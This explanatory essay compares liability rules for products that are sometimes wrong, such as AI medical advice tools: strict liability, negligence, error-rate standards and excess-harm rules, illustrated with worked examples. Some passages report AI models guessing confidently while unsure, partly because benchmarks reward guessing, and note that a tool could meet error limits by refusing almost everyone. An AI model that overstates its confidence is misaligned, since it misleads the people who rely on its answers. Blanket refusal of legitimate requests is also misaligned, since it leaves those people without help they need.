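# Liability for products that are sometimes wrong: paying per incident or by error rate

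## What is the difference between paying per error and paying by error rate?

Liability law determines who pays when a product hurts somebody. Much of it developed around products that cause harm because someone made a mistake in building them, such as a car with badly fitted brakes. Diagnostic tests, medical implants, self-driving cars and chatbots match that description less well, because they will harm some people however carefully their makers build them, and the makers usually know this in advance.

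Suppose people use a medical advice tool a million times a year, and 200 of its answers do serious harm, such as leading someone to take the wrong dose or stay at home with a heart attack. A court could make the company pay every victim the tool harmed, or make it pay only if it was careless. A regulator could instead set the individual cases aside and ask whether 200 in a million is too many. Depending on the approach, the company could owe money to all the victims, a few of them or none.

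### The rules and their vocabulary

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever injured them, even if the two have no contract. The money a court awards is called damages, and it usually matches the loss, including hospital bills, missed wages and an amount for pain.

Per-incident liability is strict liability for each harmful error, whatever the product's overall record. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove fault, as the economic study *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) explains. An incident is one occasion on which an error harms somebody, so the medical tool has 200 incidents a year and its maker faces up to 200 bills. The error must still have caused the harm. If a patient's heart attack would have been fatal even with prompt treatment, the family has a weak claim, because the bad answer probably made no difference.

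Under negligence, the company pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, such as skipping a test that any competent developer would have run or ignoring months of complaints about one dosage error. If it took reasonable care, the 200 victims (or their insurers) bear the losses.

Under product liability, the branch of tort law that deals with goods, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law demands. Claimants must prove this even though product liability is often described as strict. The rule comes close to per-incident liability if courts infer a defect from almost any accident, and looks more like negligence if they demand proof that the maker should have chosen a better design. Whether failing too often can itself be a defect is disputed.

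A performance standard requires a result, such as "no more than 100 serious errors per million answers", and leaves the maker free to choose how to reach it. The error rate is the number of serious errors divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they are counted. For the medical tool, that is 200 per million answers, or one in 5,000. A maker that breaches the standard might face a fine or have its product withdrawn from sale. Under an excess-harm rule, the maker pays for the harm above a benchmark error rate. With a benchmark of 100 per million, it pays for 100 of the 200 injuries, but nobody can say which 100, which is awkward when there are victims to compensate.

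| Rule | What triggers payment | Who bears the residual harm (what remains after every precaution worth its cost) | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-incident liability | Each harmful error | The maker | That the error caused the harm, and the size of the loss |
| Negligence | Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | The victims | A failure of care, and that it caused the harm |
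| Product liability | Harm from a defective product | The victims, if the product meets the legal standard | The defect, and that it caused the harm |
| Performance standard with a fine | An error rate above the maximum | The victims, unless another rule or fund pays them | The number of serious errors and the exposure |
| Excess-harm rule | Harm above the benchmark | The victims, up to the benchmark | Errors, exposure and the benchmark itself |

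Suppose a smaller rival answers 100,000 questions a year and seriously harms 50 people. Under per-incident liability, the rival's maker pays for 50 injuries and the big tool's maker pays for 200. If the law instead sets a maximum of 300 serious injuries per million questions, the big tool's maker owes nothing because its rate is 200 per million, while the rival's maker is in breach at 500 per million. If the big tool doubles its users without getting any better or worse, its maker's per-incident bill doubles but its error rate stays the same.

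Paying by error rate also requires evidence of how many people used the tool, and often only the company has the logs. A judge hearing one patient's per-incident claim doesn't need that evidence.

A tort suit comes after the harm, whereas a regulator can act before sale by demanding test results or a licence, or by forbidding the product. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, uses an old example to explain why one might prefer to wait. Steam trains throw sparks that sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. A ban stops both the fires and the trains, even if the trains are worth far more than the crops. Liability lets the railway pay for the fires and keep running, or shut down if it cannot afford to. The drawback of waiting is that someone has to be harmed first, and with a medical tool, money may not be able to repair the harm.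 Error-rate rules can apply before or after sale. A regulator might demand trial results showing fewer than 100 serious errors per million, or allow the tool to be sold and count the errors at the end of the year.

### What "inevitably wrong" means

With a given technology and budget, a maker can usually get rid of one kind of error only by accepting more of another or by making the product less useful. Errors are not strictly inevitable, since a tool could avoid wrong answers by never answering.

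The standard example is a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. Suppose the medical tool gives each user with chest pain a risk score and sends everyone above some cutoff to hospital. Of 10,000 users, 100 are having a heart attack. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.) With a low cutoff, the tool misses 2 of the 100 heart attacks and raises 3,000 false alarms, sending healthy people to hospital. With a higher cutoff, it misses 15 and raises only 500 false alarms. The company could eliminate misses by sending everybody to hospital, but the tool would then be useless. Only a better score, from better data or a better method, reduces both kinds of error at once. A law that makes the company pay for misses but not for false alarms will tend to push the cutoff down, whether or not hospitals can handle the extra patients.

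Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also decline to answer. Asked for the safe dose of an unfamiliar drug, a model can give a number or say that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, try to explain why models so often give the number anyway. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

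Their argument starts with the base model, which is what a developer has after the first stage of training, when the system has learned to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Suppose that every statement in that text is true. Kalai and colleagues show that the base model should still produce falsehoods, by way of a simpler task: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can do this crudely, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. So where the training text gives no means of telling true statements from false ones, the model will generate some false ones as well. The bound is

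err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and m is the share of statements it would misclassify in a test that is half true statements and half random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid responses to erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold, which is the difference between the share of the model's output above it and the share of real text above it. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ is usually small because the first stage of training reduces it. Birthdays also follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

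The bound does not apply to finished products, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else will not hallucinate, but it will be little help with questions outside that range, such as what is causing an unusual rash.

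Developers train base models further, partly to remove falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how the field tests them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that declines to answer, much as a student scores higher by answering every question on a multiple-choice exam.

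The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

Liability works in much the same way. If a harmful answer costs a company nine times what a good answer earns it, the company profits on average from answering only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues considered matching a test's penalties to real-world harm but judged it impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Damages do vary with the harm in each case, but it takes a lawsuit to determine the amount.

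### How often current models are wrong

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, compares two 2025 models that show the tradeoff between errors and refusals. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its accuracy was two percentage points lower, but it made about a third as many errors.

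The 2026 models are much better, but they still differ in how readily they answer. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning that right answers barely outnumbered wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the autumn 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 out of 100, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that models found too easy.

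Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly, more than any other model, but scores only 46, which implies that it gets about 22% wrong. The published scores for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it gets roughly 59% right and a little under 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Claude suits a user who wants the most right answers. If each mistake took 9 points off the score, which might suit medicine better, Gemini would score about 17 and Claude about −130.

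Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", on which Gemini 4 Argon does best at 4%. The name is easy to misread because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong would have a rate of 100%.

A newer model can be less cautious than an older one. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither has search tools. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In testing Opus 5, Anthropic also found what it called a surprising number of cases where the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

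Developers' own figures are lower and harder to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that Astra's figure dropped to 2% for a while after the launch and then went back up. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions the test contains.

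OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a further test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that error rates on such hard cases will be far higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI released a successor in November, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the GPT-6 Astra numbers are from the previous generation.

An older chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers ordinary use. In 2025, with web browsing on, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. At 4.8%, a million answers would include 48,000 with a major mistake, which is 240 times the 200 harmful answers from the imaginary medical tool. Most factual mistakes presumably hurt nobody, because the user notices or the point does not matter, so none of these percentages is the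 kind of error rate a liability rule would need.

### What the achievable rate depends on

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, existing technology provides a baseline level of accuracy for free. The developer, the company that builds the system, can pay to improve on it. Each further improvement costs more than the one before, costs climb faster when the baseline is already high, and perfect accuracy would cost an infinite amount. These assumptions seem reasonable, but they are not measurements.

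The number of incidents also depends on the deployer, the hospital or firm that uses the system, and on whether its staff have the time and motive to check the output. In one example, a physician relies on an AI diagnosis based on a fabricated study. If the physician checks and finds the fabrication, the hallucination harms no one.

The tool's total of 200 harmful answers therefore depends on how much its maker spent, what that year's technology allowed and how often the tool could refuse to answer. Spending and technology are limited in any given year, but a tool can refuse any number of requests, so refusing more is the easiest way to reduce errors. Refusals can also cause harm, because a person with chest pain who is told "I can't help with that" may stay at home, just as they might after a wrong answer. Unless the law counts some refusals as errors, a company could meet even a very strict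 maximum error rate with a tool that declines almost everyone.

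## How much will a company spend on preventing errors under each rule?

Preventing the last few errors can cost more than the harm they do. Economists who study accident law therefore look for the rule that leads a company to stop spending on precautions when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, rather than the rule that produces the fewest accidents.

The standard model comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, h for the harm an accident does and p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it. Society bears the cost of the precautions and of the accidents that still happen, so the best x, which Shavell calls x*, makes this sum as small as possible:

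x + p(x)h

Suppose the medical advice tool again has a million uses a year and an average loss of $100,000 for each person it seriously harms, and its maker can choose among four levels of spending on care. These figures are invented too. The last three columns give the maker's total yearly cost, which is care plus any damages.

| Spending on care | People harmed | Strict liability | Negligence | Excess-harm rule |
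|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | $100m | $100m | $80m |
| $10m | 400 | $50m | $50m | $30m |
| $25m | 200 | $45m | $25m | $25m |
| $60m | 100 | $70m | $60m | $60m |

Under strict liability the maker pays for both prevention and the harm its tool does, so its cost is also society's cost, and spending $25m is best for both. Spending only $10m would save $15m but add 200 injuries, which amount to $20m of harm. Spending $60m would cost another $35m and prevent only $10m of harm. The court has to establish only what harm the tool did, because the maker will choose $25m on its own.

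The negligence column assumes the court has worked out that $25m is reasonable care. A maker that spends $25m owes nothing to the 200 people it still harms, so spending more would not reduce its liability. If it spends $10m, it is negligent and must pay all 400 victims, which brings its total cost to $50m. In general, a maker that spends less than x* bears x + p(x)h. That is at least x* + p(x*)h, and therefore more than the x* it would have paid by taking due care. The economist John Brown first proved these results for both rules in 1973.

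Under the excess-harm rule, with a benchmark of 200 injuries, a maker that spends $10m on prevention also pays for the 200 injuries above the benchmark. Its total bill is $30m, compared with $25m for taking enough care to meet the benchmark. *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2004) calls this an "improved negligence rule". Under ordinary negligence, it points out, a court has to know what precautions the company took and what it should have taken. Under the excess-harm rule, the court needs to know only how much harm occurred and how much would remain with the right precautions. This matters for precautions that outsiders can't see, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example) or, for a software company, perhaps how attentively staff read through bad answers. Courts can't write these precautions into a standard of care, but they do affect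 the number of injuries.

All three rules can lead the maker to spend $25m on preventing errors. The remaining $20m of harm falls on the maker under strict liability and on the victims under the other two. Who bears it doesn't affect the maker's spending decision, which depends on how much the maker's liability falls when care improves. Raising spending from $10m to $25m lowers the maker's total cost by $5m under both strict liability and the excess-harm rule. Under negligence, the total falls by $25m because the maker escapes all its liability at once, and this sudden drop matters a good deal when courts make mistakes.

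Who bears the $20m can also affect how careful users are. In Shavell's model, victims who receive full compensation take no care, and the usual remedy is to deny or reduce damages for people who were careless. The model's prediction seems overstated for a medical tool, since few people would risk an untreated heart attack for $100,000. It is more plausible for financial losses, or for a hospital that could check the tool's output but knows the developer will pay.

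### How much the product gets used

Shavell's model covers both care and the activity level, meaning how much people use the product. If the company spends $25m on care, each of the million uses costs $25 in precautions and carries a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $100,000 injury, which is $20 of expected harm. A use is therefore worthwhile only if someone values it at more than $45.

Suppose the company could sell another 500,000 uses at $30 each, which is all they are worth to customers. Under strict liability it would lose $15 on each, so it wouldn't sell them. Under negligence it bears the $25 cost of each use but not the $20 in expected injuries, so it sells them and makes $2.5m, while another 100 people suffer injuries worth $10m. According to Shavell, this happens because courts judge how carefully a company acts and hardly ever ask whether it should have done less of the activity, partly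 because they would struggle to work out the right amount.

Shavell assumes that injurer and victim are strangers, whereas most people hurt by the medical tool are its own customers. If they knew about the $20 risk, they would pay $20 less, so the harm would reduce the company's revenue. But probably few users of a medical chatbot could estimate that risk.

Cooter and Porat (2005) argue that the excess-harm rule solves the activity problem. Their example is a factory whose smoke does 150 units of damage. Precautions costing 15 would cut the damage by 30, and producing less, at a cost of 10 in lost profit, would cut it by another 20. Under negligence, the factory takes the precautions but doesn't reduce production, which leaves damage of 120. If it must pay for any damage above 100, it also produces less.

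This works only because the benchmark is an amount of damage. A regulator might instead set the medical tool's benchmark as a rate of 200 serious errors per million uses. The extra 500,000 uses then raise both the permitted and the actual number of injuries from 200 to 300, and the company pays nothing. Its incentive to expand is the same as under negligence. If the regulator instead fixes the total at 200 injuries a year, the company would owe $10m for the extra 100, so it does not sell to those customers.

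But a fixed total requires someone to choose a number for each company, including new ones. And if the tool takes customers from a rival that harms 500 people per million uses, there are 300 fewer injuries for every million uses that switch, yet the safer company pays for each injury above its total.

Much of the spending on a better software model is a one-off cost that doesn't grow with use. If all of the $25m is a one-off cost, the right amount to spend depends on how much the product is used. A company with 500,000 uses a year should spend $10m, for a total cost of $30m, because spending $25m would bring the total to $35m. A company with four million uses should spend $60m, for a total of $100m against $105m. A uniform benchmark of 200 errors per million uses would be too strict for the small company, whose best rate is 400, and too lax for the large one, whose best rate is 100. Under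 strict liability, each company would choose its own best rate.

### When nobody can prove which errors were avoidable

In the negligence column, a company that spends $10m pays all 400 victims. But 200 of them would have been hurt even if it had spent $25m, and in principle a negligent defendant owes money only for harm that its negligence caused. Ben-Shahar's *Causation and Forseeability* (1997) illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. If a stadium ought to have a ten-foot fence but has a nine-foot one, the owner should pay for harm from balls that cross between nine and ten feet, but not from balls that would have cleared a ten-foot fence.

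If courts could tell which wrong answers the precaution would have prevented, the company would pay for 200 injuries, its total would be $30m, and it would still prefer to spend $25m. But nobody can tell, so all 400 victims come to court with the same evidence, that half of the injuries were avoidable. A civil claimant normally has to show that negligence was more likely than not the cause, and a 50% chance isn't enough, so all 400 lose. The company's total cost is then $10m, and it saves $15m by leaving out a precaution that would have prevented $20m of harm.

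Suppose a company spends nothing on prevention and causes 1,000 injuries, 800 of them avoidable. Every victim can show an 80% chance that their injury was avoidable, so the company pays all of them, including the 200 whose injuries it could not have prevented. Its cheapest plan is to take the easy precautions and stop once injuries fall to 400, twice the unavoidable number, because no victim can then show a better-than-even chance.

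*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) gives real cases on either side of this line. In one, a contraceptive device raised a woman's risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%, which is less than double, and she recovered nothing. In another, a swine flu vaccine multiplied the risk of a nerve disorder by about 3.4, and the claimant recovered in full.

In a single dispute, a court can sensibly limit mistakes by deciding for whichever side is more likely to be right. But when a product has a steady error rate, the odds are the same in every case, so the court keeps deciding for the same side and its mistakes never even out. Lawyers discuss this problem as "recurring misses", which is also the title of Farber (1990), published in the same journal issue as Levmore (1990), *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs*. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty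 Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, warned that a 50% threshold can distort behaviour because some defendants face too little liability.

The usual remedy is to pay victims in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Courts in 24 American states already do a version of this in medical malpractice, under the loss-of-chance doctrine. Suppose a patient already had a 60% chance of dying and a doctor's negligence made death certain. If the court values the death at $1m, the family receives $400,000. Pressman wants courts to do the same in every tort case, including product liability, which would also reduce awards to people who now clear the threshold and recover in full. For the medical tool, each of the 400 victims would receive $50,000. The company's total would be $30m and it would go back to spending $25m. Its bill is the same as under the excess-harm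 rule, but this rule also determines who gets the money, because every victim receives half compensation.

Courts don't always apply the threshold this strictly. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, give an example in which negligence raises the chance of an accident from 40% to 50%. Only a fifth of the accidents come from the negligence, so under the textbook rule no victim wins and the injurer has no reason to be careful. But they cite evidence that many courts ask only whether the negligence increased the risk, and award full damages if it did. In *Evers v. Dollinger* (1984), a malpractice case, the New Jersey Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the added risk had been a substantial factor in the injury. In a court like that, the company that spends $10m pays all 400 victims, as in the table.

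A software developer might be able to tell whether a missing precaution would have prevented some errors. The developer could run the same question through a version of the tool that has the precaution and see whether the error disappears. Someone would have to build that version first, and because many models answer differently each time, the test would often give only a probability.

Strict liability has a milder form of the same problem, since the victim still has to link the injury to the error. A heart attack patient who had only a 40% chance of surviving with prompt treatment can't show that link, however bad the tool's advice was. The maker therefore pays only for patients with good prospects, and spends too little on preventing the kinds of error that hurt the very sick.

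An excess-harm rule doesn't require proof of who was harmed, because a regulator can work from statistics. In one of Cooter and Porat's examples, radiation from several factories raises the number of cancers in an area from 80 a year to 100. Nobody can tell which 20 people the factories harmed, but the regulator can still charge the factories for the 20 extra cancers.

### Charging several companies for the same excess

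*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat 2007) recommends a rule for cases where an agency can measure the total harm but not each company's share of it. Water pollution is the standard case. Suppose five factories each do 150 units of damage to a river, and each could cut that to 100 at a cost of 25. The agency sets a target of 500 for the river. If it divides the excess equally, a factory that cleans up saves itself only a fifth of 50, which is 10, so it doesn't clean up. The paper's rule would charge every factory for the entire excess. Cleaning up then saves each factory 50 and costs it 25, so all five do it, the river meets the target and no factory owes anything.

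The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed something close to this in 1988. Under her scheme, each polluter pays a charge on total pollution above the target and receives a subsidy when the total falls below it. Cooter and Porat drop the subsidy because the polluters could collude. If five factories each receive the full value of every unit the group removes, together they collect five times what the improvement is worth, so they will cut pollution far more than makes sense. Florida has used a cruder version around the Everglades, where a tax on farmland was due to rise in steps unless the farmers together cut phosphorus runoff by more than 25%.

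Most of this machinery is unnecessary when there is a single developer whose errors a regulator can count. The developer has no one else's harm to pay for, so total liability is the same as the excess-harm rule. It also has nobody to collude with, which removes the main objection to Segerson's subsidy.

One gap in the rule does carry over, because a developer that meets the benchmark never pays for the $20m of residual harm and so ignores it when deciding whether to launch. If the tool brings in $35m a year and care costs $25m, the developer launches and keeps $10m, although its users suffer $20m of harm. Cooter and Porat suggest a flat participation tax equal to the residual harm. Here the tax would be $20m, which would raise the developer's total to $45m, the same as under strict liability.

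They exempt hospitals from the tax on the grounds that a hospital following best practice doesn't cause the deaths that still occur. A medical advice tool is somewhere between a factory and a hospital. Without the tool, some of the 200 people it harms would have seen a doctor, and others would have searched the internet and done no better. The tax should cover only harm to those who would have seen a doctor, and nobody is likely to know how many there are.

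The version for several companies also matters when a developer and a deployer both affect the result. Cooter and Porat imagine one hospital that diagnoses melanoma and another that treats it. Of the patients who go through both, 20% die, compared with 15% under best practice, and no one can tell whether late diagnosis or poor treatment is to blame. Each hospital pays for the full five-point excess. A developer and a clinic that uses its diagnostic software could be in the same position. Cooter and Porat warn that a hospital can also lower its death rate by turning away advanced cases.

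### When the numbers are wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the court or regulator knows the right standard and sees every injury. The next table shows what the company spends when one of those assumptions fails. It assumes full damages for negligence, as in the first table, and a benchmark written as a total of 200 injuries unless the row changes it.

| Mistake | Strict liability | Negligence | Excess-harm rule |
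|---|---|---|---|
| Standard too lax ($10m of care, or 400 injuries) | $25m | $10m | $10m |
| Standard too strict ($60m of care, or 100 injuries) | $25m | $25m, and pays all 200 victims | $25m, and pays for 100 injuries |
| Half the injuries never come to light | $10m | $25m | $10m |
| Company blamed for 300 injuries it did not cause | $25m, plus $30m in extra damages | $25m | $25m, plus $30m in extra damages |

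Strict liability uses no benchmark, so an error in setting one matters only under the excess-harm rule. If the benchmark is too strict, the company pays more but still saves $100,000 for each injury it prevents, so its care doesn't change. (With a benchmark of zero, the rule is strict liability.) If the benchmark is too lax, care falls, which in this example happens at any benchmark above 250. Cooter and Porat prove the same asymmetry for polluters, but warn that polluters facing too strict a target might collude to clean up too much. A lone developer has no one to collude with, so it is reasonable to err on the strict side, as long as the extra cost doesn't stop a worthwhile product from launching.

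Under negligence, a standard that is slightly too strict distorts spending more than one that is far too strict. Suppose a fifth option costs $35m and leaves 170 injuries. It is wasteful because it costs $10m more than the $25m option and prevents only $3m more harm. If the court makes it the standard, the company will still comply, since $35m is less than spending $25m and paying all 200 victims. Under an excess-harm rule with a benchmark of 170 injuries, the company would spend $25m and pay $3m for the 30 injuries above the benchmark.

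Cooter and Porat suggest that a regulator who doesn't know the right benchmark can search for it by starting with a lax target and tightening it each year until companies would rather pay than improve. That works when precautions come in small steps, but here they come in large ones. With a benchmark of 300, the company keeps spending $10m and pays $10m for the 100 injuries above the benchmark, because the next improvement costs $15m. The regulator would conclude that the target was too strict and loosen it, when it should have tightened it to 200. A lone developer might also hold back an improvement, because it knows that its own results determine next year's target.

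Undetected injuries are a bigger problem. If only half of the victims ever connect their injury to the tool, a company under strict liability that spends $10m on prevention pays $20m in damages, for a total of $30m. Spending $25m would bring the total to $35m, so the company spends $10m. In this example, it makes that choice whenever it pays for less than three-quarters of the harm. The excess-harm rule does even worse. If the company spends $10m, the regulator counts only 200 of the 400 injuries, which matches its benchmark of 200, and charges nothing. Negligence still leads the company to spend $25m, because it then owes no damages, whereas spending $10m would leave it paying for half of the 400 injuries, for a total of $30m.

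If half the injuries go unreported, the underreporting can in theory be corrected by charging $200,000 for each reported injury and comparing the reports with a benchmark of 100. But this requires knowing how many injuries went unreported. Cooter and Porat's result about strict benchmarks covers only errors that add or subtract a fixed number of injuries. They note that proportional errors, such as missing half of all injuries, change the value of each improvement and so change behaviour.

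Contrary to their claim, random errors that average out to zero can weaken incentives if a rule charges for bad years and gives nothing back for good ones. Suppose the count is 50 too high in half of all years and 50 too low in the rest, and that $3m of the $25m goes to a monitoring programme that prevents 40 injuries. The programme is worth keeping because it prevents $4m of harm. If the company drops it, its payment rises by $4m in a high year but doesn't change in a low year, because the 190 counted injuries are still under the benchmark. Dropping the programme therefore adds an average of $2m to its payments and saves $3m, so the company drops it. Paying the company a subsidy in good years, as Segerson proposed, would restore the full incentive, but a legislature seems unlikely to pay a company for injuring only 150 people. Lowering the benchmark to 150, so that the company is never below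 it, would also restore the full incentive, but the company would pay more.

Courts can also blame a company for too much. In the last row of the table, they hold the company liable for 300 injuries that would have happened without the tool. The company takes the same care as before, because no precaution would have prevented those injuries, but each use now carries another $30 of liability, so the company will withdraw the uses that don't earn enough to cover it. Ben-Shahar's example is a carmaker that has to pay for accidents caused by bad roads and so makes fewer cars. Under negligence, a company that has taken due care avoids this liability, provided that the court recognises that care. Shavell's model leaves out the isolated lapses that careful organisations still make. If it included them, even a careful company would sometimes lose in court, and negligence would carry some of the costs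 of strict liability.

Stremitzer and Tabbach compare the rules when courts misjudge the standard of care and some defendants can't pay in full. Proportional liability, in the version that gives each victim a share of damages, does better than the other negligence rules. It also does better than strict liability as long as the court's standard isn't too lax. Stremitzer and Tabbach don't model undetected injuries, and in that case proportional liability lacks the protection of the cliff. If half of the 400 victims never come forward, the company that spends $10m pays the other 200 half damages each, $10m in total. Its combined cost is $20m, so it has no reason to spend $25m.

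## Does liability for every error amount to a ban?

Opponents of per-incident liability often argue that it would in effect ban AI products. Any version of a product will sometimes make harmful errors, they say, so a maker that must pay for each one will have to pay however careful it is, and a company that cannot avoid paying cannot operate. A Georgia court reasoned along similar lines in 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI in the defamation case Walters v. OpenAI.

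Liability for every error doesn't amount to a ban just because some errors are unavoidable. Companies can't avoid paying wages, yet they still operate. Whether a company can sell a product depends more on the size of its costs than on whether it can avoid them. The medical advice tool costs $25 a use in precautions and $20 in injuries, so its maker can cover both and still sell it to anyone who values it at more than $45 a use.

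The main historical example in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* is workers' compensation. In the nineteenth century, injured factory workers mostly bore their own losses. Workers' compensation laws then made employers pay for nearly every workplace injury, whoever was at fault. Employers kept hiring, fitted guards to their machines and made workers use them, and accident rates fell. Other things probably contributed to the fall, but the laws didn't close the factories. The laws also fixed the payment for each type of injury and took away the worker's right to sue for more, so employers knew what an accident would cost them.

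AI companies have no such price list. One commenter on Wentworth's post asked whether his rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the September 11 attacks. Another thought not, and valued each death at $150,000, a typical life insurance payout. Someone replied that a verdict over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder came to about $25 million per victim, even without punitive damages (extra money meant to punish the defendant). If the medical tool's 200 injuries cost $25 million each, liability would add $5,000 to every use, and the opponents would be right. Wentworth agrees that punitive damages work like a ban, and would allow them, if at all, only where few victims bring claims.

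A high error rate doesn't necessarily mean a high bill. In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of summaries, or by his calculation 16,000 wrong summaries a second. He thinks that the ruling "could be devastating" for the feature, but that most of the errors are benign. If one wrong summary in a million did $10,000 of harm, Google would owe a tenth of a cent per search. If one in a thousand did, it would owe a dollar per search and would presumably switch the summaries off.

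### Competing with people who rarely pay

Liability steers customers towards the safer product only if providers of the alternatives also pay for the harm they cause. Human clinicians mostly don't. The best-known evidence is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which doctors reviewed about 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a malpractice claim. The researchers estimated that there were about 27,000 negligent injuries and 3,600 claims statewide, and most of the claims they examined did not match an injury they had judged negligent. The data are old. Doctors also pay for claims that have no merit, so they pay more in total than the eight cases suggest.

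Suppose, generously, that human clinicians pay for a tenth of the harm they do. An advice line staffed by nurses costs $30 a call and makes 60 serious errors per 100,000 calls, while the medical tool makes 20. As before, each error does $100,000 of harm.

| Per use | Nurse line | Medical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running it, including precautions | $30 | $25 |
| Expected harm | $60 | $20 |
| Share of the harm the provider pays for | A tenth | All |
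| Lowest price that covers the provider's costs | $36 | $45 |
| Total cost, including harm to patients | $90 | $45 |

The tool costs society half as much, but the nurse line is $9 cheaper to buy. If a million callers choose the nurses for that reason, 400 more of them suffer serious harm. Callers who understood the risks would choose the tool, because they would bear $54 of expected harm themselves with the nurses and none with the tool. Few callers know these figures, and an insurer or employer that chooses for them may look only at the price.

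Lowering the tool's liability to the human level would be a poor solution. With the precautions in the earlier example, a maker that pays for only a tenth of the harm would do best to spend nothing on care, and its tool would injure 1,000 people per million uses, compared with the nurses' 600. Under an excess-harm rule with the nurses' rate as the benchmark, the maker would spend $10m on care and the tool would injure 400. With the earlier benchmark of 200, the maker would spend $25m, as before, and could sell the tool for $25 a use. This benchmark would remove the price disadvantage without weakening the incentive to take care, but the 200 people injured would receive nothing.

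Charging the nurses in full would also work. Wentworth recommends something similar for medicine. He thinks doctors order pointless tests because tests protect them in court, while neglecting basics such as handwashing that protect patients. He argues that if hospitals had to pay for all harm that occurred under their care, a pointless test would no longer save them money. But hospitals treat people who are already ill, so someone would still have to decide which harm the hospital caused.

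Outside medicine, liability rules can instead favour software over people. Schneier points out that a company is liable when the writers it employs get things wrong. If it could avoid liability by blaming software, it would have a reason to replace its staff with a cheaper system, even one that made more mistakes. Air Canada tried this defence after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. It argued that the bot was responsible for its own actions, and lost.

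### Charging only for the added risk

Ariel Porat, who developed the excess-harm rule with Cooter, has proposed a related change to ordinary lawsuits. His *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) describes a doctor choosing between two equally effective treatments. Treatment A has a 1% chance of injuring the patient's left arm, a harm worth 50,000. Treatment B has a 1% chance of injuring the right arm, a harm worth 40,000. The doctor carelessly picks A, and it injures the patient's left arm.

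Courts would make the doctor pay 50,000. But to decide whether the doctor was careless, they would compare the two expected harms, 500 and 400, and find that the wrong choice added only 100 to the expected harm. If the doctor makes the same mistake with 100 patients, on average one patient suffers a harm of 50,000 and another avoids a harm of 40,000. The mistakes cause 10,000 of net harm, but the doctor pays 50,000. Porat would subtract the "offsetting risks" and award the injured patient 10,000.

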